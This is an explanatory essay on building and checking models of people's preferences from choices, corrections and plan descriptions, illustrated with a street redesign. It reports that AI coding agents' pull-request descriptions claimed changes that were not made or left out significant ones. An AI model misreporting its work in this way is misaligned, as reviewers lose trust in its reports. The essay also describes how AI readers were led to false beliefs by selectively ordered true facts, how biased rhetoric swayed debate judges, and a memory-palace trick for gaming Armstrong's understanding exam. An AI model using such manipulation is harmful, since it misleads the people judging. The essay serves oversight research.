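For films, the ten dimensions include emotional depth, action, humour and suspense. For moral dilemmas, they include privacy, efficiency, respect for tradition and moral integrity.

The system can now describe any choice by ten numbers instead of 4,096. It projects the difference vector onto each direction:

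uₖ = vₖ · δ

The number for humour is large and positive if option a is much funnier than option b, and near zero if they are equally funny. When it is near zero, we learn little about the person's sense of humour from their choice.

### From a choice to a sentence, and back

After each choice, the system picks the three dimensions on which the options differed most, relative to what is usual for each dimension. It writes a sentence about each, such as "You love emotional depth". The verb comes from a five-step scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" through "aren't into", "are indifferent to" and "like" to "love". The system chooses a higher step when the chosen film had more of the quality than the rejected one, and the step rises with the difference.

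The researchers tried two ways for people to correct these sentences. In the first, a person can only affirm or remove a sentence. In the second, the person can move it to any of the five steps. Each step stands for a number, and a removed sentence counts as zero. Averaging the numbers for each dimension gives θ̄, the weights that the person's corrections suggest.

The final weights θ have to fit both the choices and the corrections. Apart from constant factors, they minimise

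−Σₜ log P(choice t | θ) + λ‖θ‖² + μ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with θ · uₜ as the difference in value between the two options in choice t. This term is large when the weights make the person's actual choices improbable. The second term, whose strength is set by λ, keeps the weights small so that a few choices can't produce extreme values. The third term pulls the weights towards θ̄, and μ sets how far to trust the corrections compared with the choices. To put θ̄ on the same scale as the weights, the system first fits the weights to the choices alone, and then rescales θ̄ to the same overall size. The calculation is fast enough to run in a web browser while the person waits.

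The method wrongly treats a dimension that never makes the top three as if the person had removed it. The dimension's entry in θ̄ stays at zero, so the third term pulls its weight towards zero. A resident whose questions never happened to involve large differences in noise would end up with a model that gives too little weight to noise.

### One choice and one correction on the street

Suppose the system knows nothing about a resident, and she chooses today's street over the redesign. She keeps 15 parking spaces and 12 mature trees but gives up a journey 3 minutes shorter. For simplicity, suppose there are only three dimensions (quick journeys, easy parking and mature trees), with one unit standing for 3 minutes, 15 spaces or 6 trees. Today's street minus the redesign is then u = (−1, 1, 2).

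A model fitted to only this choice gives each difference a weight in proportion to its size. With λ at 0.58, which happens to produce round numbers, the weights are −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The negative weight means the model now predicts that she dislikes quick journeys, because she chose the street with the slower one.

She might care a great deal about speed. In these units, the weights from the original street example are 1.2 for speed, 0.3 for parking and 0.6 for trees. A resident with those weights would still choose today's street 57% of the time.

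The system shows her three sentences: "You aren't into quick journeys", "You like easy parking" and "You love mature trees". The first is wrong, since she puts up with the slower journey only for the trees. She can remove it or, in the other version, change it to "You like quick journeys". If the five steps stand for −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, removing it gives (0, 1, 2) and changing it gives (1, 1, 2). The system rescales these values and fits the weights again, here with μ at 2.

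| | Choice only | Sentence removed | Sentence changed to "like" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on quick journeys | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Weight on easy parking | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Weight on mature trees | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Chance she accepts a plan that only saves 3 minutes | 45.0% | 48.8% | 52.5% |

Removing the sentence doesn't fully correct the mistake, because the choice still counts as weak evidence against speed. Changing the sentence instead gives the weight on speed the right sign. Either way, the model is close to guessing about the last plan, which is about what we should expect from one choice and one correction.

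### What the experiments found

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people read pairs of actions from moral dilemmas and picked the more ethical or understandable one. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. A third of the participants only chose, a third could also affirm or remove sentences, and a third could also change the category. To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each choice from the person's other 19.

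The table gives accuracy gains in percentage points. The last two columns use the values of λ and μ from the experiments, and the other two use values tuned afterwards on different participants.

| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films | Dilemmas, live settings | Films, live settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 | +7.3 | +4.6 |
| Adding affirmed or removed sentences | +4.5 | −0.7 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
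| Adding chosen categories | +2.3 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The first row shows the largest effect, but ten random directions out of 4,096 dimensions are a weak baseline. A stronger one is the ten directions along which the options vary most, found with a standard technique called principal component analysis. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. So people got a model they could read without any loss of accuracy, which may be more valuable than the eight points.

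The evidence for corrections is weaker. With tuned settings, three of the four gains are statistically significant, but with the live settings, only the 1.8-point gain on dilemmas is. A city that wanted the benefit would first have to find good settings for its own residents, and the researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people. It is also unclear which kind of correction to offer, because affirming and removing worked better on dilemmas, while choosing categories worked better on films.

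Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. They therefore suit a survey in which residents will answer five questions but not fifty. Even twenty choices don't make the model's predictions very accurate. In simulations where people followed the formula exactly, a model with named dimensions and no corrections predicted 56% to 59% of the remaining choices on dilemmas and 62% to 65% on films.

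### Summaries that people like

At the end, participants in the two correction groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their corrections and one from a model that didn't. They also rated a prediction from each model.

In the film experiment, people who had affirmed or removed sentences preferred the summary that used their corrections by an average of 1.07 points on a six-point scale and rated its prediction 0.70 points more accurate, but the corrections hadn't improved the model's predictions of their choices. On dilemmas, where the same kind of correction did improve accuracy, the average preference for the corrected summary was only 0.47 points.

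One likely reason is that people recognised their own answers. If someone has just confirmed that they love suspense, a summary with suspense near the top will look right to them, whether or not they choose what to watch for its suspense. Some sentences are also hard to reject, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", especially when the task was to choose the more ethical action.

A resident's approval of their profile is therefore poor evidence that the model will predict their choices. Asking for approval may still be worthwhile, because people could be more willing to take part if they can see and change what a system has inferred about them.

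### Dimensions that miss most of the difference

The researchers also measured coverage, the share of the variation between options that the named dimensions capture. They included wines and chatbot responses in this measurement, although they ran no experiments with people on those.

| Options | Dimensions | Coverage | Compared with the best unnamed directions | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
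| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15% | 58% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 15% | 47% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17% | 53% | 0.90 |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 6% | 14% | 0.54 |

Dimensions with low coverage can still predict preferences well. Coverage measures how much of the variation in the embeddings the dimensions capture, and much of that variation, such as the names of the characters in a film, has nothing to do with what people want. On dilemmas, the named dimensions captured little more than half as much variation as the best unnamed directions but predicted choices better.

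The chatbot figures are more worrying because the fifteen dimensions left out 94% of the variation and overlapped heavily. "Practicality", which is listed alongside "actionability" and "efficiency", had an independence of only 0.38, where 1 would mean that it shares nothing with the other dimensions. When dimensions overlap, the model can't separate their effects on a choice. A person who removes the sentence about practicality may only shift its weight onto actionability.

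Descriptions of street plans could turn out more like those of films or more like those of chatbot responses, and a city would have to measure this before relying on the method. It would also need to let residents raise concerns that the language model never listed. In these experiments, people could correct a sentence but not add one. GUIDE lets people add concerns, because it proposes a new dimension when a remark fits none of the existing ones. A resident who writes about noise at night could put it on the list.

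## Checking that people understood and that nothing important was left out

People asked about two world states judge the description they read. For the invented street, leaving something out of the description can change the predicted answer a lot.

| Left out of the description | Value difference | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3 | 43% |
| The parking spaces | 0.0 | 50% |
| The trees | +0.9 | 71% |
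| The faster journey | −1.5 | 18% |

The trees contribute −1.2 to the value difference, so leaving them out multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^1.2, or about 3.3, even though every sentence the resident reads is still true.

The omission also damages the preference model. Suppose every resident reads the version without the trees and 71% accept, which corresponds to a value difference of +0.9. The journey and the parking fully account for that difference (1.2 − 0.3), so the best fit gives the trees a weight of zero. The model will then predict that residents don't care about trees, although nobody told them about the trees. Testing it on held-out choices wouldn't reveal the mistake if those choices were based on the same descriptions, because the model would predict them well.

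### Armstrong's exam

Armstrong's first answer to this problem was to test the person. In an early post, *Humans as a truth channel*, he imagined one AI passing information to another with a human as the only go-between. *True understanding comes from passing exams*, from 6 February 2017, develops this into an exam:

1. Two AIs start with the same beliefs, P, about some subject, such as what the street will be like in ten years.
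2. Someone assembles a huge pool of yes-or-no questions, each with a probability of nearly 50% according to P. For every question, the pool also contains its negation.
3. The first AI receives new evidence, updates its beliefs to P′ and talks to the person, trying to get P′ across.
4. A random draw picks one question. The second AI, which still knows only P, explains the question in terms the person is likely to understand.
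5. The person answers yes or no, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

In the street example, the question might be whether at least 12 mature trees will be standing. P could be a forecast made before anyone has seen the redesign, and P′ the forecast that takes the redesign into account. A resident who has heard only about the journey and the parking has to guess the answer.

Most of these rules exist to prevent cheating. The person answers only one question because nobody can answer a billion, but the pool of possible questions has to be vast so that the first AI can't have the person memorise the answers. The second AI can't know P′, because it could then give away the answer in its explanation. It also can't see or talk to the person, because it could then extract what the first AI had said and work out the answer itself, and the person would be relaying a message without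 understanding it.

The fifty-fifty rule deals with a simpler trick. If the right answer were "no" for 99% of the questions, the first AI could tell the person to always say "no". Including each question's negation makes exactly half the correct answers "yes", whatever the evidence turns out to be, so this advice would be right only half the time. And because the probability of "yes" for each question is close to 50% under P, the second AI has no useful hint to pass on.

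Holding the exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong proposed holding it at random, perhaps one time in a thousand. That way, the first AI always has a reason to prepare the person properly.

The exam has an advantage over fact-checking because it tests what people believe after reading. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that true statements can lead AI readers to false beliefs. Their system selected and ordered true fragments of news to suggest a rumour without stating it. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and an AI reader concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models they tested accepted such rumours more than 65% of the time. A resident who reads that the redesign moves the bus stop and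 that the corner café will close may also assume that one causes the other. Both sentences would pass a fact-check, but an exam question about why the café closes could reveal the misunderstanding.

### Passing without understanding

One commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* proposed a way to beat the exam. The first AI compresses its advice into a short code, which the person memorises using a memory palace, by picturing objects in a familiar place. The second AI then translates a question about obscure proteins into "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm color?" The person can answer correctly without having learned anything about proteins.

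Armstrong first replied that the second AI gets no information from the person, so it would have to explain how to use the code without having seen it. When the commenter pressed the point, Armstrong agreed that the trick could work if the person was able and willing to do it. But he thought it was brittle, because both AIs would need to know the exact sequence, and adding some uncertainty between them might break it. He was most unsure whether memorised data would beat something like real understanding when there were more than a billion possible questions.

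Another commenter doubted that suitable questions exist. The exam needs a huge set of formally defined questions that people can't understand at first but could understand after an explanation. The commenter could only think of examples like whether the 2,356th parameter of some dynamical system would exceed 21.783 at a certain time. The thread contains no reply to this.

The objection is less serious for a street. A record with 200 variables and 50 thresholds for each would give 10,000 questions, or 20,000 with their negations. Most would already be in plain terms, so the second AI would have little to do.

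Language models can also write the questions. The benchmark *CaptionQA* (2025) has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, and a language model has to answer them from a caption alone. *CapRL* (2025) uses the same kind of test to train a model, rewarding it for captions that let another model answer questions about an image it can't see. Because a model answers the questions instead of a person, both test whether the description contains the information, but not whether a tired resident would take it in.

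*JL1-CC&QA* (2026) comes closest to an exam about state differences. In it, a language model writes questions and answers about what changed between two images of the same place, such as where the most significant change occurred. Because the model works partly from existing descriptions of the changes, its questions are less likely to cover a change that those descriptions missed.

### How many answers the exam needs

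A single right answer shows very little, since a guesser gets it half the time. Suppose a description raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. To detect this, we can use the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. Since only scores above chance count as success, the number of answers required is about

n = ((1.645 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24) / 0.10)² ≈ 153

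Here 1.645 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for those two standards, 0.25 and 0.24 are the variances of a single answer at 50% and 60% accuracy, and 0.10 is the difference in accuracy we want to detect. With 150 answers, guessers would get 75 right on average and would get at least 86 right about 4% of the time. People who are right 60% of the time would get at least 86 right about 77% of the time.

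If each resident answers one question, the city needs about 150 residents. If it holds the exam once in a thousand conversations, it needs about 150,000 conversations to reach them. A description that worked better would take far fewer answers to test, since about 23 are enough to tell 75% accuracy from 50%.

Even on a large exam, a resident can score well without knowing the one fact that matters. A resident who knows the answers to 199 of 200 questions and has to guess the one about the trees would score 99.75% on average. A commenter raised this problem in 2017, pointing out that most differences between P and P′ might be insignificant to people. Armstrong replied that this "is indeed an issue" and that he was thinking about it.

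### Which facts are important

The exam rewards an AI for teaching people about many variables, most of them pointless. Armstrong wanted people to learn about things like the presence of free humans rather than the air pressure in Antarctica. On 2 June 2017 he therefore proposed an important-facts criterion, which requires that no short true statement would radically change the person's verdict.

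He saw a problem with this, because someone can present a true fact in the worst possible light. In his brain-slug example, the AI could then explain that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories. So he suggested a second version, in which a person still counts as understanding the important facts if a short true statement would radically change their verdict but further true statements would undo that change.

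A resident who hasn't heard about the trees fails the first version if a drop in the chance of acceptance from 71% to 43% counts as radical. Suppose five of the twelve trees are diseased and will soon die anyway. If she counts only the other seven against the plan, the value difference is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.7 = +0.2, and the chance of acceptance rises to 55%. That reverses less than half of the drop, so she probably fails the second version too.

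But the second version can also be too lenient. Suppose the redesign includes a playground that is worth +1.2 to her, and nobody has mentioned that either. Learning about the playground would bring her from 43% back to 71%. The second version would therefore count her as understanding the important facts, even though she knows about neither the trees nor the playground. Her verdict happens to be right, but fitting a model to it would reveal nothing about how she values either one.

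The order of the facts doesn't affect these calculations, but it might affect a real reader. A resident might first hear that the city will cut down twelve trees, become furious, and take the disease for an excuse when she hears about it later. Her neighbour might hear about the disease first, resign himself to losing trees, and barely react to the felling. They would then know the same facts, but she would oppose the plan and he would support it. If no other true statement would improve their understanding, both would pass both versions of the criterion despite reaching opposite verdicts.

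The criterion can therefore show that a person has heard enough, but not that their verdict is the only one an informed person could reach. A city could test how much the order of the facts matters by giving residents the same facts in random orders and comparing their answers.

### The devil's advocate

Nobody can check every short true statement about a street, so the criterion needs something to search for the damaging ones. In July 2017 Armstrong gave this job to a second AI, the devil's advocate. It looks at a proposed world ω, the present world w, and the list of changed variables, and tries to produce a sentence s that meets three conditions:

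1. The sentence is an understandable and accurate description of the difference between w and ω, according to the accuracy test A.
2. The list doesn't already cover it, so adding s to the list makes a more accurate description than the list alone.
3. The person agrees that s is an important fact. Armstrong also considered requiring them to agree that it is important and negative.

Suppose the list for the street includes only the journey and the parking. "The street will lose fifteen parking spaces" fails the second condition because it is already on the list. "The new tarmac will be slightly darker" presumably fails the third. "The street will lose twelve of its twenty mature trees" meets all three.

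Before the person decides, other AIs may defend the proposed world, and the two sides can go back and forth, provided their descriptions are accurate. For example, a defender could point out that five of the trees are diseased, and the devil's advocate could answer that the other seven are healthy.

If the devil's advocate loses, the system accepts that its variables describe the world well and can use them to judge it. If the devil's advocate wins, the list is missing a variable. The obvious remedy is to add one for trees and start again. Armstrong noted that having many variables makes it easier to find well-described worlds, but he also thought the system might need some preference for fewer variables, to stop the number from getting ridiculous.

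The second condition uses the phrase "more accurate", which requires a scale, but Armstrong defined A as a test that a description either passes or fails. We could use the exam as the scale, counting s as an improvement if people who have read it answer more questions correctly.

A bigger problem is that the devil's advocate may lose only because it was bad at its job or the person was hard to convince. How much we can learn from a loss depends on how good AI systems are at noticing what a description leaves out. Worlds that someone has designed to pass such inspections are even harder to check.

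### How well AI systems notice omissions

Recent tests suggest that AI judges are much worse at noticing omissions than false statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on medical notes that summarise a consultation. They took correct notes and either removed a fact or added or altered one. The judges saw the transcript and scored each note. Eight versions of the judge preferred the correct note 79% to 94% of the time when the other note had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing one, where 50% is chance.

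Rewording the instructions or taking several votes barely helped. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. A single prompt that did this flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of perfect ones. The eight original judges ran without extended reasoning, so their results may understate what the best current models can do.

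This remedy suits difference descriptions because the system already has a list of changes and can check whether the description mentions each one. If the record counts trees but has no variable for shade, the check would catch a missing sentence about the trees but not the loss of shade. The devil's advocate is supposed to find that kind of gap.

Using several different critics should also help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter here because a devil's advocate that raises many trivial objections would soon wear people out.

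### Whether critics help people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment most like using a devil's advocate. They asked people to find flaws in summaries of a text, with or without eight critiques written by a model. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the critiques were about things the summary left out.

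Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to spot. People found this flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% of the time with it. The writers considered a similar share of people's criticisms valid in both cases (73% without help and 71% with it), so people weren't simply accepting every criticism the model generated.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can often detect that a summary is bad without being able to describe the flaw. Similarly, a devil's advocate that produces no objection may have detected an omission it can't describe. One could ask it for the probability that something important is missing, as well as for a sentence describing what is missing.

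*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt-collection filings against a list of legal requirements. The study found that the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by over 25%. On one requirement, people made 62% fewer errors. Unlike these reviewers, a resident reading about a street has no list of what the text must contain.

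The benefits are less clear in group decisions. Participants in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) worked with an AI devil's advocate, and one junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described its effect on the outcome as subtle, and some doubted it was worth the mental effort.

### Why the defenders matter

Debate experiments bear on the exchange between the devil's advocate and the defenders, because they compare hearing two opposed AIs with hearing only one.

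Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In 448 sessions, two AIs argued opposite sides, and in another 448, a single AI argued for one side, which was correct half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 participants across all their experiments. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

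| Study | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the third row probably overstates the benefit, because people who started at 41% would have reached 50% just by abandoning their first belief and flipping a coin. Still, debate helped in both studies, while having a single adviser didn't help in either.

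In 140 of the sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran, a person started with the right answer and a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these people still had the right answer at the end. A devil's advocate without any defenders is also a single adviser. It has to tell the truth, which should make it less dangerous, but it could still talk people out of a good plan by dwelling on every real drawback.

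Asking several people also seems to help. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of small groups by a vote that gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Replacing the people with AI judges is riskier, because debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

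Truthful debaters can also win for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AIs argue over who was guilty in detective stories, using only facts from the story. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length, or appealing to people's tendency to stick with what they heard first. Among 369 participants, the rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments would probably have a smaller effect.

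For a resident who starts at 50%, a shift of 8.6 points is equivalent to changing the value difference by about 0.35. At the weights used for the street, that is the value of three and a half trees, even though she has received no new information about the plan.

This complicates the important-facts criterion, which treats a radical change of verdict as a sign that a fact mattered. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that AI counterarguments could reverse people's judgements in moral dilemmas with no correct answer, especially when people were already unsure. Choices between two streets are often like that. To separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the rhetoric, a system could have the devil's advocate find the fact, then itself show other residents that fact in one plain sentence. If their verdicts change too, the fact probably matters.

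### Descriptions of changes

The participants in these experiments worked with summaries, court filings, factual claims and detective stories. None of the experiments asked them to judge a description of how two world states differ, and no known experiment has tested a devil's advocate on such a description.

Programmers use such descriptions every day. When an AI agent changes a program, it usually submits the new code with a written account of what it changed. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 of these submissions and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. Among 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions that they studied more closely, 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made and 22.0% left out significant changes.

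The true rate is probably higher than 1.7%, because the automatic test caught only 55% of the mismatches researchers had found by hand. It relied on rough clues, such as a description that was short for the amount of code changed. Reviewers could read both the code and the description, yet they accepted 28.3% of the submissions with clear mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Residents have no equivalent of the code to read, so they would be less likely to notice an omission.

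The figures from Saunders and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a critic might help in the street example. Suppose residents read the description that leaves out the loss of the trees, and 27% of them discover the loss unaided, while 45% discover it with a critic's help. Acceptance would be about 63% without the critic and 58% with it, compared with 43% if everyone knew about the loss.

An experiment would need roughly 1,400 residents in each group to detect that five-point difference reliably. It could instead measure understanding directly by asking residents, after they have decided, how many trees the plan removes. About 110 in each group would then be enough to tell 27% from 45%.

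## Checking described preferences against actual choices

People can understand an accurate, complete description of a plan and still choose for reasons it doesn't mention. A resident may read that the redesign removes twelve trees, tell the city that trees matter most to her, and then vote for whichever plan has the sunniest drawing. A preference model based on her statement would give trees a large weight and so wouldn't match how she votes.

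### Predicting choices from words alone

The main test is to predict held-out choices from the descriptions alone. Those choices should come from people who saw the options in full. Otherwise, no one may notice when a description leaves something out, as with the missing trees.

The result means little without baselines. Guessing gets 50% of two-way choices right. A model that learns directly from the options' embeddings or full text, without the descriptions, gives some idea of how predictable the choices are. If the descriptions predict 62% of residents' choices and this model predicts 70%, the descriptions recover 12 of the model's 20 percentage points of gain over chance, or 60%, and miss whatever accounts for the other 8.

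Another useful check is to have a language model predict the choices without any descriptions. Its training data contains a lot about what people tend to like, so it may predict them just as well as it would with the descriptions, in which case the descriptions didn't improve the predictions. If a resident's descriptions predict her neighbour's choices as well as her own, they contain nothing specific to her.

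### What people said and what they rewarded

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 in which people said what they wanted from a chatbot and then rated chatbots' responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses it to compare those stated preferences with the ratings. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100, which gave 29,347 scored responses. The analysis compares the scores that one person gave to different responses to the same message, so it doesn't matter that some people score more generously than others.

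The researchers measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven stood in for the surveyed attributes. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factuality. The survey did not cover the other five. The table shows how much the score changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between responses to the same message.

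| Feature | Surveyed attribute it stands for | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |

Nobody had asked participants about the feature most strongly related to their scores. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, but warnings and caveats made almost no difference to their scores. This may only show that warnings are a bad measure of safety, since participants didn't perceive responses with more warnings as safer.

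The researchers therefore measured each attribute in three ways and checked whether people who gave it a higher priority also rewarded it more. The figures are the extra points of reward per standard deviation of priority, averaged over the seven attributes.

| Measure of the attribute | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| The stand-in feature | 0.08 |
| All twelve features, weighted to match people's perceptions | 0.42 |
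| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

The first figure is indistinguishable from zero. The last is clearly positive, so people who valued creativity tended to prefer models that others found creative. When the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average fell to −0.06, which suggests that the match isn't only due to some models being better at everything. But the perceptions are averaged over many people and cover only the responses they chose, which could explain some of the advantage.

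Participants whose written comments in other conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A difference of one standard deviation in these requests corresponded to a difference of 0.78 points in the weight, compared with an average weight of 5.56. The link held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. By contrast, people's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't detectably predict the weight they gave to length.

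A comment such as "too long" refers directly to a difference between responses, while "factual and informative" doesn't make clear whether a longer response would be better. People also write comments after seeing real responses, when they have something to complain about. The evidence has weaknesses, though. The program that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests, and about a quarter of the comments it flagged were mistakes. Oddly, requests had no detectable link to the weight on length in the same conversation.

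People also rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite response. These ratings were strongly associated with how they perceived the response on that attribute (a standardised association of 0.55) and barely associated with its length (0.03). Someone who says she chose a response because it was informative is probably reporting her impression honestly. But people also perceived longer responses as more informative, so length may have contributed to that impression.

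On held-out choices, a model that made the same predictions for everyone ranked 65.8% of response pairs correctly. None of four ways of adding stated priorities detectably improved on this. Adding written comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model that still used no information about individuals raised it by 1.11 points.

Chen and colleagues did find stable differences in how much weight people gave to length, but six conversations were too few to measure each person's weight. They also cite a follow-up of 530 PRISM participants two years later, in which training on individuals' own data again brought only marginal gains. A city with five answers per resident should probably rely mostly on the average of all residents, and ask about parking spaces and trees instead of "convenience" and "character".

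### Rules that reproduce choices

Other researchers start from the choices and look for words that explain them. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process and looked for the list that best reproduces choices people have already made:

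1. Show a language model two texts and which one a person chose, and ask for short rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group similar rules by their embeddings.
3. Keep one rule from each group at random.
4. Have a language model apply each rule to all the pairs, and count how often it picks the text that the person chose.
5. Drop the rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keep the few with the most right answers minus wrong ones.

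A language model then uses the final list of rules to predict new choices. The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between AI responses, using 65 choices to find the rules and another 65 to test them. They also reversed all the choices to see whether the rules could describe preferences that the language model would not have guessed.

| Predictor | Original choices | Reversed choices |
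|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o without rules | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 68% | 66% |
| A wordless model tuned on the same choices | 69% | 38% |

On the original choices, the rules recovered nearly all of the tuned wordless model's gain over chance, but GPT-4o did slightly better without them, so the 68% alone overstates their contribution. The reversed choices are better evidence that the rules carry information, since the rules raised accuracy there from 27% to 66%. Without the testing and filtering steps, accuracy was only 41%, so most of the value comes from checking the rules rather than from the language model's initial guesses about why people chose.

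The method also found rules that few people would endorse. In three of six runs on the original choices, the list included a preference for wordy or redundant responses. On larger datasets, the rule to select a response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 57% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' responses.

The word "overly" is misleading here. A rule favouring responses with redundant information matched only 40% of relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 35% in PRISM, so people tended to choose against redundancy. They may have liked long responses because those contained more information. Similarly, it would be misleading to say that residents prefer "overly large car parks" if they just wanted somewhere to park. Findeis and colleagues warn that the rules only correlate with people's choices, and that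 quite different lists of rules can reproduce the same choices equally well.

### Features that separate chosen from rejected responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for differences between responses before asking a language model to name them. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's, and a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, converts the result into 32 numbers, one per feature. Only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs where the number is large and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies the description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the model's judgments correlate significantly with the number. A formula much like Bradley–Terry then estimates how each feature affects people's choices, controlling for response length.

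Only the last step uses the choices. The earlier steps show which preferences the data could reveal. For example, choices between equally noisy streets can't show how much people mind noise.

Across seven datasets, the 32 numbers scored 0.672 on a measure of prediction where guessing scores 0.5, and a wordless model scored 0.766. The numbers achieved about two thirds of the wordless model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which describes a very similar method, calls it striking that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in each dataset.

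However, these predictions use the numbers, not their descriptions. On average, only about 20 of the 32 numbers had a description that passed the check, and the average correlation between a number and its description was 0.33. The descriptions alone would probably recover less than two thirds.

Movva and colleagues were surprised by how often people's own explanations matched the features. A language model matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to one of the roughly four features on which the responses differed, compared with 33.3% for features on which they didn't. People were evidently mentioning real differences, but this doesn't show that those differences decided their choices.

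Some of the preferences were troubling. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were for toxic content. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 choices where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a model on the modified data, its score on a safety test (where guessing would score 25%) rose from 8.9% to 46.2%.

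In another dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. A model trained on these choices might wrongly learn that people dislike sustainability even when it is relevant. Preferences also reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes gained votes on Reddit but lost them among people rating an AI assistant.

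### One trait at a time

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, use a simpler procedure. A language model reads each pair of responses and, for each of 40 traits such as politeness or confidence, marks which response has more of it or that the trait doesn't distinguish them. The toolkit then compares these marks with people's choices. It can also generate new traits to test, using the steps of *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

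For each trait, let r be the share of pairs that it distinguishes and a the share of those in which people chose the response with more of it. The trait's strength is

strength = r × (2a − 1)

Suppose one street plan is greener than the other in 80% of pairs, and residents choose the greener plan in 60% of those. The strength is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16. This equals the share of all pairs in which they choose the greener plan (48%) minus the share in which they choose the less green one (32%).

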